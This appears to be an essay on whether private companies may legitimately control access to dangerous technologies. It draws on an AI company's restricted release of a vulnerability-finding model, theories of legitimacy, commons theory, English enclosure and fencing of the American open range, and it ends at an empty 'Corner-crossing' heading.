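# Private Companies' Control over Access to Dangerous Technologies: Its History and Its Legitimacy

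## What private gatekeeping is and what makes it legitimate

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organizations and withheld it from everyone else (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but it cited no law, license or government order for its choice of recipients.

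A private company decided who could use a powerful and dangerous capability. The question of whether a company may do this, and under what conditions, is older than AI. Landowners who fenced pasture, printers who controlled the presses, drug makers and DNA manufacturers have all faced some version of it.

### Gatekeepers, dual use and trusted access

A gatekeeper is whoever decides who may use a resource or technology. A state that licenses explosives is a gatekeeper, and so is a village that decides whose cows may graze on its mountain. A private gatekeeper is one outside the state, such as a company or guild.

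Gatekeeping is hardest when a technology is dual-use, meaning that its useful and harmful applications rest on the same capability. When a program finds an unknown flaw in an operating system, the same finding can help the maintainer repair it or help a thief break in. Anthropic has said that the abilities that make its own models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them valuable for repairing software. Engineers therefore cannot remove the dangerous capability without removing the useful one. Filters can block some requests, but a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. Anthropic promised from the start that security professionals whose legitimate work was hindered by its filters could apply for an exemption.

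That arrangement is a form of trusted access, in which a provider gives a capability only to users it has vetted. By October 2026 Anthropic had divided its program for security professionals into three tiers with different levels of access. Trusted access shifts the decision from what the tool may do to who may use it, so someone has to set the criterion, check applicants and turn some away.

Arguments about such decisions often treat owning a technology, restricting its use and regulating it as the same thing. To own something is to hold property rights in it, and different people can hold different rights in the same thing. One person may have the right to use a forest, another to manage it, another to keep people out and another to sell it. Someone who restricts use exercises the right to keep people out, and need not be the owner. A hired warden, for example, can restrict entry to land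 he does not own. A regulator makes rules that bind even people who have no dealings with it, usually backed by coercion. When Anthropic turns down an applicant, it restricts the use of its own product, but it does not forbid the applicant from finding a similar model elsewhere or a competitor from building one.

Private refusal and state regulation can be hard to tell apart in practice. If one company holds the only supply, its refusal has much the same effect on the person refused as a ban would. A state may also delegate some of its power to decide to a private body, which then regulates in the state's name. Ownership therefore allows a company to refuse to sell in ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't settle whether the company may still refuse when doing so affects the safety of people who were never its customers.

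### Belief in authority and the right to it

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept. Someone can lack that right even when their decision is legal, wise or popular.

The sociologist Max Weber called an authority legitimate when the people under it believe in it, whether because the order is old, because they have faith in the ruler, or because they trust its legality. He wanted to explain why some systems of rule last, and he thought that belief produced steadier obedience than self-interest or habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this sense with the normative one, which concerns whether an authority has the right to rule.

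A company can have legitimacy in Weber's sense. If a laboratory has a reputation for caution, customers, rivals and ministers may accept its decisions, which helps explain why a restriction holds. But their acceptance does not give the laboratory the right to impose the restriction. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) gives two reasons for distinguishing the belief that a state is legitimate from its right to rule. First, calling a state legitimate is a claim about the state, but Weber's account makes it a claim about its subjects' feelings. Second, Weber's account would let a state increase its own legitimacy by indoctrinating its subjects, and many people have come to believe in the rights of rulers who had only irresistible power. The second objection applies fairly well to companies too, since they can use public relations to encourage belief in their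 right to decide.

One objection to a purely normative standard is that it explains little about how institutions actually win acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that some theorists doubt the two senses separate so cleanly. David Beetham, for example, holds that a power relationship is legitimate if one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people in it. For gatekeepers, though, the normative sense has to come first, because a restriction may affect people who have never heard of the gatekeeper and so have no beliefs about it.

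Simmons then distinguishes justifying an institution from showing that it has a right to rule. Justifying an institution means answering the objections that some alternative would be better or that the institution does wrong. A state's legitimacy is its exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to coerce those who do not. Following John Locke, Simmons makes this right depend on the actual history between the state and each subject, above all on whether the subject consented. He compares the state to a business, which may be good to have and may treat its willing clients very well, but does not thereby gain a right to have you as a client.

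Gatekeeping reverses the example, because the company is turning clients away. Refusing someone a product does not impose a duty on them, so it ought to require much less than a right to rule. Simmons notes that some theorists use "legitimacy" to mean only a liberty, a moral permission that places no obligation on anyone else. A company that withholds its own product may need nothing stronger. It needs much more if it wants outsiders to refrain from building the same thing, or asks for a law that binds its competitors to the restriction.

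The usefulness of a restriction also does not settle who should impose it. Simmons argues that a general duty to support just states would not tie anyone to one state in particular, since it would apply to every just state alike. Gatekeeping raises the same problem, because even if somebody must restrict a dangerous technology, it could equally be the company that built it, a professional body or a ministry. Kant thought that necessity could solve this problem. If people's rights are secure only under a common system of law, he argued, they are obliged to enter one whether or not they have agreed to. Simmons finds the inference poorly explained. Even if it works, it supports public law, and a company would have to show why it should stand in for the state.

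Expertise may give a company a stronger claim to authority. On Joseph Raz's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgment. A company that has spent months testing a model may well know more about its dangers than most applicants. But Raz's test applies person by person, and an experienced security researcher might fairly say that her judgment is as good as the company's.

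All this theory developed around governments. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* extends the standard to governance "in all its forms", but its examples (a state, an international agency and a municipality) are all public. Applying the standard to companies goes a step further, and the case for doing so is strongest where a company's decision has public effects and the people affected cannot easily go elsewhere.

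### Why knowledge is not like pasture

The best-known modern argument for restricting access to a resource comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

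In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) illustrates the standard version of the commons problem with numbers. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals well for a season. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units. If one keeps to his half while the other grazes as many as he can profitably sell, the first loses 1 and the second earns 11. If neither holds back, both earn nothing. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing whatever his neighbor does, since he gets 11 instead of 10 if the neighbor holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the neighbor overgrazes. If both act on this reasoning, they earn nothing, although each could have earned 10.

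Many readers of Hardin concluded that only the state or a private owner could save the meadow. Ostrom, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics for her work on shared resources, thought both remedies too sweeping. In the game, the players cannot change the rules, but real herders often can. They might sign a binding contract and pay for its enforcement themselves. With the figures above, each herder would gain as long as his share of the enforcement cost stayed below 10.

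Hardin's pasture is an open-access resource, which anyone may use and no group manages. Common property is a resource that a defined group shares under its own rules and may close to outsiders. Ostrom (1990) gives the example of Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people where the anthropologist Robert Netting did fieldwork. In 1483 its residents signed articles under which a foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to the communal mountain pasture. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of the money. The villagers have prevented overgrazing, and the land has stayed productive for centuries.

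Exclusion does not require a single owner, and a gatekeeper can answer to the people who use the resource. In Törbel all citizens vote on the village statutes, but the outsider who bought a field had no vote. In Simmons's terms, the rule could be legitimate with respect to the citizens who had agreed to it but not with respect to him. Most people whom a gatekeeper turns away are in his position.

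Ostrom warned against stretching Hardin's model of a shared pasture into a metaphor. She observed that writers notice one or two similarities between a real situation and the model, then imply that the rest must match too. Knowledge differs from the pasture on the central point. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, class scientific knowledge with public radio and world peace as goods that everyone can enjoy without reducing the quantity or quality left for others. A thousand more people can read a chemical formula without changing it. Hardin's reason for limiting the herd, that each added animal leaves less grass for the others, therefore doesn't apply, and excluding people from knowledge deprives them of it without saving anything for the rest.

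Danger can justify closing access to knowledge, since one person's use may harm others. On a shared pasture, one extra cow does very little damage, so a quota works. But one malicious user of a dangerous technique may be enough to cause a disaster, so a gatekeeper has to judge people and their purposes rather than limit the total amount of use. Knowledge is also hard to restrict, because anyone who learns something can pass it on. Ostrom and Hess point out in *Artifacts, Facilities, and Content* that digital networks can restrict access to information as well as widen it. For example, a company that offers an AI model only through a cloud service can later cut off a user, which the publisher of a printed recipe cannot do.

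### Five questions for comparing gatekeepers

The same five questions apply to whoever controls access to fenced fields, printing presses or AI models. The questions about danger, effect and loss help determine whether a restriction is justified. Those about authority and challenge help determine whether this gatekeeper has the right to impose it, and a gatekeeper may meet one of these two standards but not the other.

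1. By what authority does the gatekeeper decide? Ownership, delegation by a state, the consent of users and superior knowledge are different grounds, and they support different powers. A company that owns a product may have good grounds for refusing a sale and none for stopping anyone else from making one.

2. Is the danger real, and has anyone independent shown it? A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the product is, and it may profit from scarcity. It may be perfectly sincere. Outsiders still need evidence that does not come from the company alone.

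3. Does the restriction reduce the danger? Much depends on how soon the people refused can get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic itself expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, so the most its restriction could do was to buy time for repairs. How much that time is worth depends on how many repairs people make in it.

4. Whom does the gatekeeper exclude, by what criterion and at what loss? Because use does not exhaust knowledge, every harmless person turned away is a loss to set against the harm prevented. Criteria also differ in how closely they track danger. A large firm is easier to vet than a researcher working alone, which makes size a convenient test, though it reveals little about what either would do with the technology.

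5. Can the people affected contest the decision, and can it end? An appeal to someone other than the gatekeeper is worth more than a request that the gatekeeper think again. For people who never consented, a real chance to object may be the nearest available substitute, although a strict follower of Locke would not accept it as one. Restrictions that begin as emergency measures also need a date or a condition for lifting them, because a gatekeeper that benefits from a restriction has little reason to declare the emergency over.

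## The enclosure of common land in England

Enclosure in England turned land that many people used into land that one owner could close to everyone else. It had gone on since the Middle Ages, mostly by private agreement, but in the eighteenth century landowners came to rely on Acts of Parliament, which could override neighbors who objected. Through these Acts, the state helped private owners exclude people from land they had depended on for their living.

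### Who held common rights

In 1750 the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Farmers owned strips of arable land scattered across large open fields, and after the harvest villagers could graze their animals on the stubble. Around the fields lay meadow, woodland, marsh and rough pasture. Besides grazing animals there, local people could take bracken and gorse, turf to burn, and stone, clay and sand for building, according to *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024).

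Some of these rights were firmly backed by law, and others only by custom. A legal right of common normally came with a piece of property. A farmer could graze as many animals on the common as he needed to manure and stock his own land, so the occupier of a cottage with no land had no right to graze animals there unless long use had established one. Gleaning, the gathering of grain that harvesters left behind, mattered a good deal to poor families, but the Court of Common Pleas ruled in 1788 that nobody had a general right to it at common law.

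Villages often regulated their commons closely. Otmoor, a marshy tract of about 4,000 acres near Oxford, served seven villages. In orders of 1647 and 1656, the local manor court limited the number of sheep and geese on the moor, chose moormen for the villages and set heavy penalties for keeping diseased horses there, according to the history of Beckley parish on British History Online. The right to graze went with living in a house. In Ostrom's terms Otmoor was common property, and Hardin's model of a pasture open to all describes it poorly.

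### From petition to fence

Parliament's enclosure procedure removed a single small landowner's power to block the enclosure of a whole parish. Before the procedure became established, every landowner had to agree.

Landowners who wanted enclosure first hired a lawyer to draft a Bill, held a public meeting about it and fixed a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then petitioned Parliament, attaching a list of every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, dissented or stayed neutral. Parliament set no official threshold for consent until 1836, when it settled on two-thirds. Before then, the working rule was that the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value had to consent, though Heldring and colleagues note cases that went through on less. A squire who held four-fifths of the land by value could therefore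 outvote thirty neighbors who shared the remaining fifth. People who used the common but owned no land were not counted.

A committee of MPs, usually from the land's county or a neighboring one, checked the Bill against Parliament's standing orders and heard petitions from people who expected it to harm them. About a fifth of enclosure Bills failed. Once a Bill became law, the commissioners it named, usually three, carried out the enclosure. A surveyor mapped the land while the commissioners heard claims and questioned residents about who had used the common and for what. Anyone who disagreed with their decisions could appeal to the county magistrates or the Court of Chancery. The commissioners' award abolished the common rights and gave each successful claimant a compact plot, called an allotment, to replace those rights and any scattered strips.

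Landowners shared the cost of enclosure in proportion to their holdings. They had to pay the lawyer, the surveyor and the commissioners, build new roads and put up fences. At Wytham, near Oxford, fencing was the main expense, according to the University of Oxford's *Enclosure in Wytham*. Heldring and colleagues cite an average total cost of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240 at once, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year.

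According to UK Parliament's *Key dates*, Parliament passed 5,265 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, including 3,828 between 1750 and 1819. The UK Parliament estimates that they affected some 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. The acreage figure must be partly a later reconstruction, because a minister told the Commons in 1911 that his department had no record of what landowners had enclosed before 1845 (Hansard 1911). These totals exclude enclosures by private agreement, which were about as common as Acts in four southern counties.

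### Otmoor

Sir Alexander Croke, a lawyer and the lord of a neighboring manor, proposed to drain and enclose Otmoor in 1787. The Earl of Abingdon, supported by representatives of 340 families, opposed the scheme, and it failed. A second attempt failed in 1801 after Croke and another landowner complained that the Bill neglected their interests.

The third attempt to enclose Otmoor succeeded in 1815. *History of Otmoor* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911), an extract from a book on village laborers, describes how armed crowds kept the notices off some of the church doors. The Duke of Marlborough and the Earl of Abingdon petitioned against the Bill, and the committee amended it until both were satisfied. Croke's objections led to further changes. Freeholders and cottagers from four parishes also asked to be heard, but their petition came late. The Commons set it aside and passed the Bill the same day.

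The Act gave one-sixteenth of the moor to Abingdon for his rights as lord of the manor. An eighth went to the owners of the tithes, a tax on farm produce that originally supported the church. The villages received the rest as separate common pastures, but those who owned most of a village's pasture by value could have it divided among individuals. When Beckley parish divided its 765 acres, nearly all went to Abingdon, Croke and the Cooke family. The Hammonds, who were hostile to enclosure, put Abingdon's initial share at about 750 acres. That figure is too high because they counted the tithe land as his. The county history lists 107 acres for his manorial right and names others as recipients of the tithe land.

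Suppose a cottager kept one cow and some geese on the moor. Farmers valued a summer's grazing there at £1 a head, and contemporary evidence suggests that cottagers could make £20 a year from geese. If the cottager rented his house, enclosure brought him nothing, because the legal right to use the common belonged to his landlord, who therefore received the compensation. An Otmoor proprietor, possibly Croke, told the Oxford newspapers in 1830 that "the poor, as such, had no right to the common whatever".

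A cottager who owned his house got a small allotment in place of the grazing, but he first had to pay his share of the cost of draining and dividing the moor, and then he had to fence the plot. The whole enclosure cost between £20,000 and £30,000, or roughly £5 to £7 10s. an acre. Most cottagers could not pay. In the spring of 1819 speculators at Charlton and elsewhere bought their claims for £5 each, equal to five summers' grazing for the cow or three months' income from the geese. The speculators persuaded the commissioners to combine these claims into one valuable estate. The Hammonds quote this account from John Dunkin, a local historian writing in 1823. British History Online also reports that only the large landowners could afford to take up their allotments.

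The enclosed land also disappointed its promoters. Arthur Young, an influential writer on farming, had reported hopes that it would rent for 30 or even 40 shillings an acre. About ten years after enclosure, even 5 shillings seemed too much. The floodwater that the improvers wanted to remove may have made the moor fertile.

In September 1830 about a thousand people walked Otmoor's seven-mile boundary and pulled down the fences. In 1832 groups of up to 150 men were still cutting fences on moonlit nights. Brown's *The Last Phase of the Enclosure of Otmoor* recounts that the magistrates asked for soldiers and London policemen because the local special constables sided with the rioters. Nobody in Charlton would give the policemen lodgings. The owners employed some watchmen themselves, but the new police force cost the county's ratepayers about £26 a week, so the public helped pay to protect the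 owners' fences.

### Did enclosure raise output?

Otmoor was an unusually costly enclosure, and its failure doesn't settle whether enclosure generally made land more productive. Directly comparing parishes with and without an Act would be misleading, because parishes that had already enclosed much of their land privately had less to gain from an Act. Heldring and colleagues therefore used the fact that some committees of MPs passed a larger share of the Bills they examined than others did. For each parish, they calculated how often petitions had succeeded in nearby parishes that would probably have faced similar committees. That success rate affected a parish's chance of enclosing by Act but should not otherwise have been related to how productive its land was.

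They applied this method to 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of which had enclosed by Act, and estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. It also raised inequality in land values, which already averaged 74 on the Gini scale, by 22 points. The scale runs from 0, when everyone holds the same, to 100, when one person holds everything.

The 45 percent figure applies to parishes whose enclosure depended on how easily Bills passed. For parishes in general, the researchers estimate a gain 75 to 78 percent smaller, or only about 10 or 11 percent. They also found that rents on individual plots rose by about 25 percent after enclosure, from which they infer a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. Private ownership does not account for all of these gains, because an Act often brought better roads too.

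Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, found no gain from enclosure in 231 farms that Arthur Young had described on his tours in the late 1760s. Allen calculated each farm's surplus, which is its revenue minus all costs except land. Open-field farms had an average surplus of £2.16 an acre, of which £0.73 went to the landlord in rent, £0.21 to taxes and tithes, and £1.22 to the farmer. Enclosed farms had an average surplus of £1.00, of which £0.65 went to the landlord and £0.24 to the farmer.

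Enclosure ended existing leases, so a landlord could raise the rent and take the surplus the farmer had been keeping, even if the land produced no more. Some of the difference in surplus came from common rights and better soil, which the first calculation ignored. After also examining land quality, Allen still concluded that enclosing open arable land had not made farming more efficient. He called its effect a "massive redistribution" of income from farmers to landowners.

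Heldring and colleagues doubt that Young's farms were representative, since he met many of the landlords at the York races. Allen argued, reasonably, that Young was an enthusiast for enclosure, so any bias in his choices would more likely have made the enclosed farms look better. A more serious problem is that Allen compared open and enclosed farms without correcting for why some places had enclosed and others had not. His sample also left out permanent pasture and the heaviest clays, where the gains may have been larger. Enclosure probably raised output a good deal in some parishes and very little in others. The two studies measure inequality differently, but both find that it rose.

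### What commoners lost

Neither study can show how much a poor household lost when its common was enclosed. One measures wheat yields, which leave out the value of keeping geese or cutting turf on the common. The other estimates inequality from records of people who owned or farmed at least one plot, so it omits laborers who did neither.

The historians J. M. Neeson and Jane Humphries thought the loss was large. Neeson wrote about the commoners of Northamptonshire, and Humphries drew attention to women and children, who did much of the work of keeping a cow and gathering fuel. Both thought common rights had given families some independence from wages. Small landowners suffered too. The Cato Institute's summary of the yield study cites earlier research in which their number fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open.

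*Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) argues that most laborers had no common rights to lose. In ten settlements in the south and east Midlands, most laborers had none before enclosure, so losing such rights cannot have made them dependent on wages. This is a strong objection for those villages, but customs varied widely, and on Otmoor the right went with living in a house. People could also depend on a common without having a legal right to it. The Otmoor proprietor may have been right that the poor had no legal right, but they had grazed animals there for generations.

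### Parliament's approval

Defenders of enclosure could point out that Parliament approved each Act after public notice and a hearing. Committees amended Bills and many Bills failed, so the procedure was more than a formality. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now find little corruption in parliamentary enclosure, although Karl Marx called it robbery.

Yet fewer than one person in ten could vote, and about 85 percent of elections were uncontested. The MPs who examined a Bill were usually county members, who by law had to hold land worth £600 a year. Anyone who wanted to object had to hear of the Bill, prepare a petition and get it to London in time. On Otmoor the earl managed to do this, but the cottagers did not. The consent rule also favoured large landowners, because an owner's say depended on the value of his land. In the Swiss village of Törbel, by contrast, each citizen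 had a vote on how to run the pasture.

Parliament's approval made enclosure lawful and gave landowners who had taken part in the decision some reason to accept it. It gave much less reason to a tenant who had no vote, no place on the consent document and no compensation. A large rise in output would not have changed that. If enclosure was as profitable as its promoters claimed, they could have compensated everyone who used the common and still profited, but commissioners compensated only the rights that people could prove.

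Parliament became more protective of commons later in the nineteenth century, when growing towns wanted open space. Campaigners founded the Commons Preservation Society in 1865, and the next year the Metropolitan Commons Act barred the official commissioners from approving new enclosures of commons around London. An Act of 1876 required enclosures elsewhere to benefit the neighborhood. By then most of the land had already been enclosed. According to Hansard, landowners enclosed 534,618 acres in England under the Acts from 1845 to 1899, about 8 percent of all the land enclosed by Acts of Parliament since 1604.

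### Enclosing knowledge

The legal scholar James Boyle (2003) extended the idea of enclosure from land to knowledge in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*. He argues that new and wider intellectual property rights now cover things that people had treated as common property or as impossible to own. One of his examples is the human genome. Companies and universities had patented parts of it, and their power to exclude others came from the state, as it did with land.

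In *Conference on the Public Domain* (2001), Boyle accepted that the first enclosure had brought investment and larger harvests, although it disrupted village life in ways that many observers found inhumane. He asked whether enclosing knowledge would bring similar gains or lead to a legal deadlock that held back creative work.

Boyle himself raises the objection that knowledge, unlike grass, is not used up, so preventing overuse cannot justify enclosing it. The usual remaining argument for enclosure is that people will not pay to produce something new if others can copy it immediately. That may justify giving inventors and authors rights over what they create, but it does not justify giving anyone control over what was already in common use. Boyle says the older approach to intellectual property kept a thin layer of rights around a common stock of material that later creators could draw on.

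## Barbed wire and the open range of the American West

The open range was public land in the western United States where ranchers grazed animals without owning or renting it. English landowners who wanted to close shared land went to Parliament, but cattle companies in the West often just put up fences, some of them around public land. Congress banned fencing off public land in 1885, and federal courts still apply the ban.

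### Grass without title

For much of the nineteenth century, the federal government let anyone graze livestock for free on land it had not yet sold or given away. Cattle stayed out all year, and ranchers did little for them apart from the spring and fall roundups. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, recounts this history in *Iron Bar Holdings, LLC v. Cape* (2025) as background to a dispute over who may cross public land in the state. The range was open only under American law, since the Shoshone, Crow, Arapaho, Lakota and other nations had lived in what became Wyoming for millennia.

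The range was legally an open-access resource, but ranchers found ways to close parts of it that they did not own. One way was to acquire the land around water sources under federal homestead laws, which let a settler claim up to 160 acres. Cattle cannot graze far from water, so a rancher who owned the only stream in a dry valley could control thousands of acres of public grass with a small claim.

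Some cattlemen used force. In Idaho, cowboys told some shepherds to keep their flock off a trail across public land and use another four or five miles away. When the shepherds refused, the cowboys opened fire and seriously wounded one of them. The Supreme Court upheld the cowboys' convictions in *McKelvey v. United States* (1922). Justice Van Devanter, who wrote the opinion, had earlier worked as a lawyer in Wyoming and represented the cattle barons known as "invaders" in the Johnson County War, an armed campaign by large ranchers against smaller ones.

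### Glidden's wire

Farmers, by contrast, needed to keep other people's cattle off their crops. English common law required livestock owners to fence their animals in. The American colonies reversed the rule, and most farmers in the West still had to fence animals out, as the economist Richard Hornbeck recounts in *Barbed Wire* (2010). A farmer without a "lawful fence" had no formal claim to compensation when a neighbor's cattle trampled his corn. Fences were expensive. In 1872 the country's fences were worth about as much as all its livestock, and the Plains had little wood for building them.

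Joseph Glidden, a farmer in DeKalb, Illinois, patented the most successful design for barbed wire in 1874. The barbs stopped cattle from pushing through, the twisted strands tolerated changes in temperature, and the wire was easy to manufacture. Glidden sold a half share in the patent for a few hundred dollars. In 1876 the country's largest maker of plain wire paid $60,000 plus royalties for half the business. Steel was becoming much cheaper, and the price of barbed wire fell from $20 per hundred pounds in 1874 to $1.80 in 1897. Production rose from 1,500 tons in 1876 to around 200,000 tons in 1900, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Good Fences Make Good Farms*.

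Hornbeck studied barbed wire's effect on farming by comparing counties with different amounts of woodland. He did not compare fenced farms with unfenced ones because farmers had more reason to fence good land. Barbed wire made fencing affordable for the first time in counties with almost no woodland, but it changed less where farmers had enough wood nearby to build wooden fences. He estimated that a county needed about 4 percent woodland for each farm to have its own small timber lot.

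Using census data from 1870 to 1920 for counties in six states, Hornbeck estimated how much more a county with no woodland changed than a county with 6 percent. Between 1880 and 1900, when barbed wire spread, the share of farmland that farmers had improved, meaning plowed, cleared or otherwise prepared, rose by 19 percentage points more in the county with no woodland. This difference is his estimate of the wire's effect. He found no comparable difference before 1880 or after 1900, or between counties with 6 and 12 percent woodland, where cheap wire should have mattered much less.

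Settlement seemed to grow too. The share of land in farms rose by 26 percentage points more in counties without woodland, but this estimate held up less well after adjusting for other differences between regions. Crop yields in these counties also rose by 23 percent more between 1880 and 1890. All of that gain was in crops that roaming cattle could ruin, such as corn and wheat. Yields of hay, which tolerates grazing much better, did not change. Good weather or better farm machinery is unlikely to explain this pattern, because either would probably have raised hay yields too.

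Over the same decade, land values in counties without woodland rose by about 50 percent of their 1880 level, relative to counties with 6 percent woodland. Hornbeck put the total benefit to farmers at $103 million, or about 0.9 percent of the US economy in 1880. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly $40 million to $166 million, and it does not subtract the losses of herders whose grass or water ended up behind the new fences.

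Some states had tried to protect crops by law. In 1871 Nebraska passed a herd law making livestock owners liable for damage to unfenced crops. The law should have helped most where farmers had no wood for fences, but during the 1870s the share of farmland that was improved in Nebraska's treeless counties fell by 22 percentage points relative to counties with 6 percent woodland. It rose only in the 1880s, by 29 points, when barbed wire was available. The law was hard to enforce on the frontier, where it was difficult to prove whose cattle had done the damage and even harder to make the owner pay.

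This is good evidence for letting people exclude others by their own means where the state is weak. The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill had already traced in 1975 how property rights developed on the Plains and how barbed wire helped people enforce them. Private control could also keep some peace, since farmers mostly avoided violent conflict with cattlemen by settling elsewhere. But that peace favored the cattlemen, because farmers had as much right as anyone to settle on the public land they avoided. Hornbeck's results support a farmer's right to fence his own fields, but not a rancher's right to fence in public land.

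### Fence-cutting in Texas

A drought in 1883 turned a long quarrel over fences in Texas into open conflict, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *N.R. Stegall to Ireland, March 31, 1884*. Cattlemen who owned no land and had always used the open range cut fences to reach grass and water. Other people joined them because some ranchers had enclosed public land along with their own, or had blocked the roads to schools and churches. Soon there were reports of fence-cutting from more than half the counties in the state.

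The cutters also destroyed the fences of ranchers who had enclosed only their own land. Sheep ranchers who had done so lost at least as much, in proportion, as cattlemen did, according to *The Fence-Cutters* (1947). In De Witt County, the owners of a large ranch persuaded three Texas Rangers to leave the state's service and guard their pasture. Many of the skirmishes involved gunfire, though only three deaths were reported.

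Many Texans at first saw fence-cutting as reasonable civil disobedience. Opinion changed in late 1883, when newspapers reported $20 million in losses and a drop of about $30 million in taxable property value, according to the magazine Texas Co-op Power. The $20 million figure is hard to believe if it refers to fences alone. In Indiana in 1880, barbed-wire fencing cost about 75 cents a rod, or $240 a mile, and at that price $20 million would have built more than 80,000 miles.

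Governor John Ireland had tried to stay out of the dispute, but he called a special session of the legislature for January 1884. Mabel Day, a ranch owner whose fences had been damaged, lobbied in Austin to make fence-cutting a felony. The legislature agreed and in February passed *An Act to Prescribe the Punishment for the Wanton and Willful Cutting* of fences. Fence-cutters faced one to five years in prison, according to the Hays Free Press's *This Week in Texas History* (2011).

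A companion law, *An Act to Prohibit the Unlawful Fencing or Enclosing, or Keeping Enclosed*, dealt with the cutters' main grievance by forbidding people to fence land that belonged to someone else. It also prohibited herding on land that belonged to the state, its public schools, its university or its asylums. So the legislature accepted that some of the fences were wrong but didn't restore free grazing. A landless cattleman could no longer lawfully cut the fence around state land or herd his cattle there.

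### The Unlawful Inclosures Act

In much of the West, a rancher could enclose public land without putting a fence post on it. This was a side effect of the land grants Congress had used to subsidize the railroads. Congress divided a wide strip of land along each proposed route into a checkerboard of one-mile squares, gave the odd-numbered squares to the railroad company and kept the even-numbered ones. It hoped the railroad would raise the value of the squares it kept enough to make up for the land it had given away. It seems to have assumed that roads between the squares would develop by themselves, but in dry south-central Wyoming they did not.

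A rancher who acquired the private squares could fence along their outer edges and close off the public squares too. By 1884 members of Congress were complaining that cattle companies had taken over large areas of public land in this and other ways. The Unlawful Inclosures Act of 1885 banned anyone without a good claim to own public land from enclosing it or claiming exclusive use of it. It also banned the use of fences, force, threats or other unlawful means to stop people from settling on public land or crossing it.

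The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in *Camfield v. United States* (1897). The defendants had built a fence in Colorado that stood entirely on their own odd-numbered squares but enclosed about 20,000 acres of public land. They argued that they could fence their own property, as landowners normally can. The Court treated the fence as a nuisance, a use of property that wrongfully interferes with the rights of others. It held that Congress could order the fence removed even if someone had to enter private land to do it. Otherwise, the Court thought, anyone who owned the odd-numbered squares could also control the public land between them.

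The Court had objected to the same sort of control seven years earlier, though without relying on the Act. In *Buford v. Houtz* (1890), cattlemen asked it to keep sheep off the squares of public land scattered among their own. The justices refused, holding that nearly a century of custom had given everyone an implied license to graze animals on unfenced public land. They also noted that the cattlemen owned only a small part of the land whose grass they wanted for themselves.

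Later cases extended the principle to barriers other than fences. A company that owned the private squares in part of Wyoming told a sheep rancher named Mackay that he could use the public squares but that it would prosecute him if he crossed its land to reach them. In 1914 a federal appeals court held that he was entitled to a reasonable way across. The court said that under the company's view of the law, even a lone horseman could not have got through except on the company's terms.

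In 1988 the Tenth Circuit considered a 28-mile fence that enclosed 15 square miles of public land and kept pronghorn antelope from their winter food. The court ordered the owner to remove or modify the fence, and said that a fence's legality depends on its effect. Landowners may still enclose public land if they leave an adequate way in, such as a gate.

These cases matter to private gatekeeping in general because they show that owning one thing can give a person control over much more. A rancher's stream or row of private squares was the only way to reach something he did not own. The courts ended this wider control but let him keep his property.

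### From open range to grazing permits

The 1885 Act stopped ranchers from closing the range, but it gave nobody authority over how many animals grazed there. By 1934 the land was overgrazed and eroding, much as Hardin's model predicts for a pasture open to all. A rancher with secure control of an area might have kept smaller herds on it, because he would have had to live with the damage. This is probably the best argument for the illegal fences, though allowing them would have rewarded whoever fenced the land first.

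Congress instead put access under public control with the Taylor Grazing Act of 1934, which allowed the Secretary of the Interior to divide public land into grazing districts and decide by permit who could use them. A permit gives its holder no ownership of the land. The Act ended the open range, and ranchers had to apply for permits to graze land they had once used for free.

That leaves the question of who should get the permits. In May 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that runs the system, canceled six permits that had let American Prairie, a conservation group, graze bison in Montana, and reissued them for cattle only. *Federal judge partially grants American Prairie injunction in bison-grazing dispute* (Collier, 2026) reports that the agency now held that livestock meant animals kept for "production-oriented purposes". *Court says American Prairie bison can stay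 for now* (Hansen) reports that Montana's governor and its members of Congress had asked the Interior Secretary to look at the permits, arguing that the bison took land out of agricultural use.

An established industry can therefore put pressure on a public gatekeeper as well. A rancher who shares one of the grazing areas with American Prairie made a reasonable case for the industry. Ranchers also conserve the land, she said, but they are in business to raise meat. Judge Brian Morris found nothing in the Act that limits grazing to operations concerned only with production. He let the group's more than 900 bison stay on the three areas where they were already grazing while the case continues. American Prairie could challenge the agency's criterion in court because the agency had to base it on a statute. The Idaho cowboys had given the shepherds no such way to contest their rule and had offered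 them only the other trail.

### Corner-crossing

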